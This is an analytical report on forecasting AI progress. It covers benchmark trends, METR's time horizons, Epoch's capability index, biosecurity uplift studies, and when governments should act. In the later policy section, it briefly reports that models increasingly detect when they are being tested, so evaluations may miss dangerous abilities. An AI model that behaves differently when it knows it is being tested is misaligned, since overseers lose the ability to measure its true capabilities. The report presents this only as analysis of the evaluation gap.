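The statistical method was slightly more accurate than the volunteers on the first two benchmarks and much less accurate on the third. It predicted that AI would match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, about a year later than AI actually did. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast might be too low, because their RE-Bench data came from tests run with little effort to get the best out of each model. They had also fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predated the new reasoning methods.

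Their 95% interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside it, but a range of nearly eight years is of little use for planning. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a score of 90% around March 2026, and the record had reached 97% by July.

### Can language models predict experiments?

New methods can make a forecast based on compute wrong, so it would help to know in advance which methods will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and with access to older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. On 35 unpublished ideas, accuracy fell to 63.6%.

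Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. The system got 29 right, while the majority view of five researchers got 22. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the researchers' result shows how hard the task is. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that specially trained small models could match or beat much larger general ones.

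Predicting a score is harder than choosing a winner. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 descriptions of benchmarks and asked it how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o had done on them. On results from 2025, GPT-5 was off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. It also did better than seven doctoral students on a small sample, where the students were off by 19.6 points. But both target models already existed, so the study tested how well GPT-5 could judge a benchmark's difficulty, not how well it could predict progress.

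Newer models can predict which experiments will succeed, to a useful but limited degree. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well five of them could predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results.

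Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, but their figures don't support comparing this to the human forecasters' error on MMLU and MATH. Opus 5.5 predicted, on average, 0.61 points of change for each point that occurred, but any forecaster who is unsure will make predictions that vary less than the results do. A well-calibrated forecaster with the same accuracy would have predicted about 0.49. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged about 80% of it (0.49/0.61), so its predictions were slightly too large.

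Language models can also forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them by providing the first 20% of real runs, along with the runs' settings and code. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, slightly above a statistical method's 0.62. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisier, the best model scored 0.43 and the statistical method 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

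### What outsiders lack

Outsiders can rarely apply the two-step method to a leading model because laboratories no longer publish the inputs. Pimpale and colleagues started from release dates because most leading models had no public compute figures. On the curve in the worked example above, GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% corresponds to about 50 times Chinchilla's compute, but OpenAI withheld the true figure, so outsiders cannot check whether the curve was right.

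Knowing the compute would narrow a forecast only somewhat. In the same example, a forecaster who knew only that the next model would use between 10 and 100 times Chinchilla's compute would have to allow for scores from 81% to 88%. The range would be wider if the benchmark's scores were on the steep part of the curve.

A more serious gap is the lack of smaller models trained in the same way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either such models or meaningful benchmark scores from many models. Laboratories can train small test models before each large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but outsiders have to combine models from different companies with different data and methods. This kind of mixture made the GPT-3 and Gopher curve miss Chinchilla by 27 points. Publishing the small models' scores and compute would therefore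 help outside forecasters more than publishing only the large model's compute.

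## How well do trends over time predict the next year's scores?

Trends over time predict the next year's progress only roughly, and the forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 gave too low a forecast for the following year. On METR's measure, a line fitted only to the fast years since 2024 was too high for 2026. The method's main advantage is that outsiders can use it, because unlike a prediction from compute, it needs only published scores and release dates.

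### Joining short trends into a long one

A single benchmark gives a useful trend only while its scores are on the steep part of the S-curve, which often lasts a year or two. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

Ho and colleagues solve this problem by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on several of them. If many models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the gap indicates how much harder the second one is. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the S-curve σ(α(C − D)) to all the scores, estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D and steepness α for each benchmark.

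The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1, which makes a WinoGrande score easy to work out by hand. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is

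1 / (1 + e^(−1 × (1.60 − 0))) = 1 / (1 + 0.202) = 83%.

The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). A model one year ahead of GPT-4 would have a capability of 2.15 and score 90% on WinoGrande, six points more than GPT-4. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a steepness of 4, the same year of progress would raise the score from 50% to 90%. Forecasters therefore can't apply the points gained per year on one benchmark to another.

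The formula fits well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It does worse when a developer's models have an unusual mix of skills. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Few models have done well on new benchmarks yet, which Ho and colleagues think makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. Forecasts that relied on those difficulty estimates would be too low.

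Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with different units.

### A backtest from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested the method by fitting a straight line to the best models available at the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line came out slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a date close to the worst case for their method. OpenAI released o1-preview that same month, and all the models that set new highs after October 2024 were reasoning models. A test from many starting dates would show how large the error usually is.

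A small error on this scale can be a large error on a benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend that could change speed once, and the best fit put the change in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate during a year of faster progress would be 0.34 units too low. On the invented benchmark above, that might mean predicting 50% when the actual score turns out to be 79%.

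The change of speed is uncertain, however. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. April 2024 is also five months before o1-preview was released, so either something else started the acceleration or the date is imprecise.

### How METR measures a time horizon

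METR gets a long trend in a different way, by comparing every model with the time people need for the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for METR's set of 228 software tasks:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. A program judges whether each attempt succeeded.
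2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two attempts of 30 and 120 minutes, that is 60 minutes. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's estimate instead.
3. Each AI model gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which gives its chance of success at any task length.

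The curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are constants for that model. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by b. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero. For an invented model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, this happens when log₂ t = 6, so the horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39. That gives log₂ t = (3.6 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 3.7, or a horizon of about 13 minutes.

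METR doesn't use release dates in its fitting, so the exponential trend isn't built into its method. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that trend, but they question whether equal multiples of the time horizon are equal gains. When they let the curve bend, it predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. The bend shows that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour in early 2025.

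Forecasts could be wrong because the next stretch of tasks could also be unusually easy or hard. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed tasks that take people at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

### From seven months to 3.6

When METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, it reported that the measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on even harder tasks.

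| Published | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 170 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | The same 170 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | The original 170 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 228 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | New, harder tasks | About 3.6 months |

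Part of the fall comes from starting the trend later, since progress before 2023 was slower. Another part comes from METR's changes to its tasks in January, when it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. This lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better but probably differs slightly in difficulty from the old one.

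The table doesn't show time horizons growing faster in 2026 than they had since 2024. November's doubling time of 3.6 months matches the old tasks' figure for models since 2024 and is longer than the new tasks' figure, so most of the drop from seven months had happened before 2026.

Individual estimates are also very imprecise. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration that spring could have been noise.

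### What the older trends predicted for late 2026

We can extend these trends to November 20, 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. One starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January set. The original trend is 196 days per doubling in METR's January calculation. At that rate, the horizon would double 3.2 times in the 634 days between the two dates, reaching 9.4 hours. Another starting point is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes.

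| Trend | Days per doubling | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 | 29 hours | 36 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 | 140 hours | 89 hours |

The original trend was too low by a factor of three over 21 months. The last column is the better test of a one-year forecast, because METR had calculated all three trends by January 2026. The result of 27 hours lies between the predictions of the two slower trends, and the fastest trend overshot by more than a factor of three. (Experts and superforecasters who answered a survey in the spring were also too cautious, at least about the 80% horizon.)

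This comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Going from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about five months, not 3.6. Both figures can be right if the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models, as happened to GPT-4 in January. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and with starting points in that range, the middle trend would predict anywhere from 19 to 82 hours instead of 36.

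### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A forecaster has to choose the shape of a trend as well as its starting year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight shapes on data since 2023. The simplest is one straight line. Two others use a pair of straight lines, split either at a single point in time or between reasoning models and the rest. The other five bend upwards. The most extreme of these is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

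To see which trend shape forecasts best, Epoch AI fitted each shape to the earliest models' scores and used it to predict the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data and repeated this. It judged the shapes mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It also removed data points, one at a time or in short blocks, to check whether a different shape would then forecast best.

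| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration found |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the three measures that accelerated, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a faster steady pace or is still speeding up. The two possibilities lead to similar forecasts six months ahead but very different ones after several years.

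The trend shape that did best in Epoch AI's comparison also depends on hindsight. The backtest from September 2024 failed because nobody could have fitted a trend line for reasoning models before any existed. The comparison is a good guide to the current trend, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

The three accelerating measures are also not independent, because they all draw heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML also involves programming, but Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models to work within its tight limits. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

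### The case that the faster pace will last

The strongest evidence for continued fast progress comes from METR's research inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in either this finding or the 80% estimate.

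If AI is the main cause, the speed-up could reinforce itself, because better models do more research and the research produces better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that better models speed up research much more than he had thought. How much that research improves the models is less certain, because experiments are also limited by computing power. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without reaching that limit. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck somewhat later.

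The case for a steeper trend line rests on unreleased models, so outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The public data are more ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace.

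### The case that it will slow

Anthropic may be a misleading example. Naam argues that much of its acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR, however, says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

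A slowdown in spending would slow progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 units in the full trend.

Growth in spending on reinforcement learning could also slow. Laboratories could multiply this spending quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. On this view, the unusually fast gains from reasoning models will last a few years in total, and then the trend will return closer to its earlier slope.

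The evidence for continued fast progress in mathematics and programming scores over the next year is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. The arguments for a slowdown are plausible, but none includes a date, and time horizons kept growing quickly through November. Over several years the arguments are much more evenly matched, because budgets can't keep multiplying indefinitely and nobody has measured how much AI can speed up its own development.

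### Scores that rise faster than real work

The fast trends are much weaker evidence about tasks that a program can't grade. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR acknowledges that its usual tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

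Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace workers. He objects to the artificial tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used. These are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job. They matter less for predicting the next measured horizon, since the same flaws affect every model tested on these tasks.

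Measurements of real work are scarce, as Costa's audit found, but OpenAI has published some from its own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rises from 13% to 35%. We can draw METR's type of curve through these two points for each month, placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of its limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

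| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the trend on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve based on two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after some adjustments, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together, so the gap between tests and real work seems widest where users need reliable results.

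Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. She tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### A forecast for November 2027

If the 50% time horizon starts at 27 hours and keeps to the original doubling time of 196 days, it will reach about 98 hours in November 2027, or two and a half working weeks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If AI research speeds up enough to halve that doubling time, it will reach about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. There is no good reason in the record so far to rule out the first two projections, but the third would require an acceleration not yet seen in public models.

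METR may struggle to find out which is right. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 270 hours would require 27,000 hours of skilled work, and many of them would probably fail to finish.

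## Does this record justify acting before a model's abilities are known?

The forecasting record justifies preparing rules before anyone knows what the next models can do, but it only weakly supports burdensome restrictions. Forecasters have underestimated AI on a test of dangerous knowledge, as they did on MMLU and MATH. But in the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work needed to build a virus, they overestimated how much it would help.

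The argument for acting early has four steps:

1. Forecasters often underestimate how soon AI will reach a given score, so a dangerous ability may also arrive sooner than they expect.
2. Governments take years to write a law and bring it into force.
3. A government that waits for proof of the ability may therefore have no law in place when models gain it.
4. The harm done in the meantime could be much greater than the cost of a law that turns out to be unnecessary.

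The first step is the weakest, because it assumes that errors about exam scores carry over to abilities that could cause harm.

### From Gopher to the "evidence dilemma"

The AI company Anthropic made an early version of this argument in February 2022, before Chinchilla and Minerva. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's loss falls predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model scored 60%. Harmful abilities might also appear suddenly, without showing up in the small models that developers test first.

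The MMLU example is weaker than it looks, because the full Gopher was more than 45 times as big as those small versions and the comparison can't show how suddenly the score rose in between. Ganguli and colleagues based their view that jumps are fairly common on their own experience, and they called for a systematic study. They also wanted more testing for harmful behavior, better evaluation tools, and experiments with different kinds of oversight, but they didn't propose restricting new models.

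In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the surprises to argue for regulation. They cited the MMLU scores of Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4 in a footnote as evidence that AI may advance much faster than many people expect. They didn't think any model then in use threatened public safety on a large scale, but they concluded that regulators should assume the next generation could. They also worried that models spread quickly. In early 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its release to researchers, and a law passed after such a leak can't recall the copies.

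The footnote by Anderljung and colleagues gives only one side of the record, since Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came close to predicting GPT-4's MMLU score a year ahead. Still, Anderljung's group needs to claim only that the next model could be dangerous, and wide uncertainty supports that even if forecasts are right on average.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

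Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. Test scores often seem to overstate practical usefulness. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests could also fail to reveal dangerous abilities. A government that waits for clear test results before acting may therefore never get them.

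### When would AI match expert virologists?

The best evidence that the surprises carry over comes from a 2025 study of biological risk, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Among other things, they predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose and fix problems in laboratory experiments.

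Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, to compare existing models with the virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, more than five years earlier than the typical forecast.

o3 reached this level within months of the survey, so the participants seem to have misjudged what models could already do more than how fast they would improve. Forecasters had a similar problem with MATH in 2021, when hardly anyone had tested what existing methods could do. Testing current models regularly would reduce this kind of error, even if forecasting doesn't improve.

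The institute also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. By the experts' estimates, the risk was already much higher than their baseline, years before most of them had expected.

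That conclusion depends on how well the test score reflects the ability to do harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, states that the test measures knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out an attack. The risk estimates are also very hard to check.

OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological and similar risks in 2025, which AI Digest's respondents had thought unlikely. This is weaker evidence. Epoch AI thinks the respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. But according to Bengio and colleagues, developers added safeguards that year because they could not rule out such help, without having shown that models could provide it.

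### Could beginners use that knowledge?

Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for building a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and half to use leading AI models as well. They gave participants no protocols and switched off the models' filters for dangerous requests. They mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

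Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
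| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents expected AI to roughly double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were too small for this to be conclusive.

The trial was too small to prove that AI was useless. Only nine people finished, five without AI and four with it, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A doubling is therefore possible, but the evidence favors a smaller effect.

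The result may also be out of date. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes that wrong advice was part of the problem. For example, the models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments. 2026 models give more accurate advice, so a larger effect is more likely today, but only another trial could show whether beginners can act on that advice.

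On computer-based biology tasks, AI has already helped beginners much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. Even on these tasks, they may not benefit from all of a model's abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, beginners using AI scored 28% on the virology test and experts 22%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

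Some biosecurity researchers argue that laboratory inexperience was never much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet group grew the cells without AI. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and an attacker would have to do more than the sequence required.

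Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after they saw the results. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the chance at 0.7%. They treated laboratory results as relevant to the risk but far from decisive.

The assumption behind the first step holds for at least one test of dangerous knowledge, but nobody has shown that it holds for the practical ability to build a biological weapon. The gap between test performance and real-world harm is probably smaller for cyberattacks, because an attacker can do most of the work on a computer. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, by 20 points in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups are already using AI in their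 operations.

### How late could a law be?

Suppose that forecasters' median date for a dangerous ability is 36 months away and that a law takes 24 months to come into force. The law is late if the ability arrives first. Forecasts of dates tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed number of months, so suppose also that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the 80% interval runs from 36/k to 36 × k months, then

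chance of being late = Φ(1.28 × ln(T/36) / ln k),

where T is the month in which the law takes effect and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the government starts now, T is 24. If it starts in a year, T is 36.

| Error factor k | 80% interval | Late if started now | Late if started in a year | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 29 to 45 months | 1% | 50% | 49 |
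| 1.5 | 24 to 54 months | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 2 | 18 to 72 months | 23% | 50% | 27 |
| 3 | 12 to 108 months | 32% | 50% | 18 |

A wider range makes the law more likely to be late even if the government starts immediately. It also reduces the benefit of starting now instead of next year, because some of the added risk is that the ability will arrive too soon for either law. For a distant threat, however, more uncertainty strengthens the case for starting now. If the median date were ten years away, an error factor of 1.5 would leave almost no chance of being late, whether the government started now or next year. With a factor of 3, starting now would reduce the chance from 8% to 3%.

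A government's chance of being late also depends on whether forecasts are biased. With an error factor of 2, if forecasts are too late and the true median is 24 months, the chance is 50% for a government that starts now and 77% for one that waits a year. If forecasts are too early and the true median is 72 months, the chances are 2% and 10%. A government that waits until the ability has appeared will be two years late in every case.

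Twenty-four months is also fast for a major law. Ganguli and colleagues were already discussing the European Commission's proposed AI legislation in February 2022. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name. Enforcement was therefore due at least 54 months after the proposal. In the example with an error factor of 2, a law that took that long would have a 77% chance of being late, even if the government started now.

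### The cost of an unnecessary law

The example so far assumes that the ability is dangerous, which the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is, and that acting late would then do 100 units of harm. With an error factor of 2, starting now lowers the chance of being late by 27 percentage points, which prevents 0.1 × 0.27 × 100 = 2.7 units of harm on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would show whether the law was needed. Starting now would then have a 90% chance of producing an unnecessary law, so it is worthwhile only if such a law does less than 2.7 / 0.9 = 3 units of harm.

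| Chance that the ability is dangerous | Highest acceptable cost of an unnecessary law |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 units |
| 25% | 9 units |
| 50% | 27 units |

These limits would be lower if the law prevented only part of the harm. They would be higher if the government learned nothing by waiting a year, because it would then face the same choice with less time left. Either way, a light requirement, such as having developers report their test results, is much easier to justify than one that delays useful models. The forecasting record helps estimate the chance of acting too late, but it is little evidence of whether the ability is dangerous, and these limits depend just as much on that.

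### The case for resilience

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Adoption can take decades, as it did with electricity, because organizations have to change how they work. On this view, a sudden rise in a benchmark score changes little right away, so governments have time to see what is happening and respond.

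Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose limiting who can build or release powerful models to keep them out of the wrong hands. Such limits concentrate control in a few companies, so a single failure can do more damage. They would rather make society resilient, with better defenses against attacks and more capacity to recover from them. These measures are useful whether the next model is stronger or weaker than expected, so governments don't have to predict its abilities first.

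The record supports those who oppose acting early in one important respect. Most of the clear underpredictions concern test scores, while forecasts of practical effects have been both too high and too low. Harm is a practical effect, so forecasts of test scores may be a poor guide to it.

A law written early may also target the wrong risk. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed four dangerous abilities, including highly persuasive disinformation. OpenAI also tracked persuasion as a major risk, but removed it from its framework in April 2025. A law that locked in the 2023 list would have kept companies working on a risk that at least one leading developer no longer ranked with the others. Anderljung and colleagues concede that overregulation could hold back innovation, and that nearly all attempts to prevent harmful uses also hinder good ones.

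### How strong are the replies?

Slow adoption is a good reason not to rush rules about jobs, but a weaker reason to delay rules about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for everyone else to adopt AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments adjust workforce policy as they see effects on the labor market, but base safety measures on what models can do and whether that changes existing risks. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and the laboratory trial is some of the best evidence that they do.

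Adoption has also been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But many of them may use it only for simple tasks, so this doesn't show that institutions have reorganized around AI.

Building resilience also takes time, so it is a form of early action rather than an alternative to it. In the 2025 biological-risk study, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimate, the two measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. Screening works whichever model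 a customer has used, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports it too, but a government would have to pass the law before it was needed.

Some overpredictions would do little harm under a well-designed policy. If an ability arrives a year later than expected, a reporting rule causes a year of unnecessary paperwork, but a ban could delay medical or scientific progress by a year and might be hard to repeal. The virology forecast was more than five years too late, while the SWE-bench Verified forecast was seven points too high. That difference is a reason to prepare early, but not to choose the strictest rule.

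A government could instead agree in advance on a trigger for action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reassessing plans when AI can complete multi-week software projects without help. If METR's 50% time horizon grows from 27 hours in November 2026 at a rate between the fast recent trend and the original one, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, between May and September 2027. That is much less than 24 months away, so such a trigger would leave enough time only if the law it activates already exists.

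## Which rules for new models still work when forecasts are wrong?

Rules that depend on testing each model work best when forecasts are wrong, as long as developers test early enough and the tests are effective. Rules based on training compute apply before anyone knows what a model can do, but they can miss a model that a new method has made better than expected. Duties to report, forecast and review help a government find out sooner that its expectations were wrong, but they don't stop a dangerous model by themselves.

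We can judge each kind of rule by what would happen if the next model were much better than expected, as Chinchilla, Minerva and o3 were.

### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

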